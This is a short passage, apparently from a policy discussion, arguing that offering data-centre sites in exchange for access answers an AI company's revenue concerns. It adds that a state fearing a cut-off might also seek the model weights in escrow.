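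Exchanging data-centre sites for access best answers the revenue objection, since the company gets electricity, paying customers and somewhere to put its chips. The company also keeps control of the weights, so a state that fears a complete cut-off would have to ask for the weights in escrow as well.
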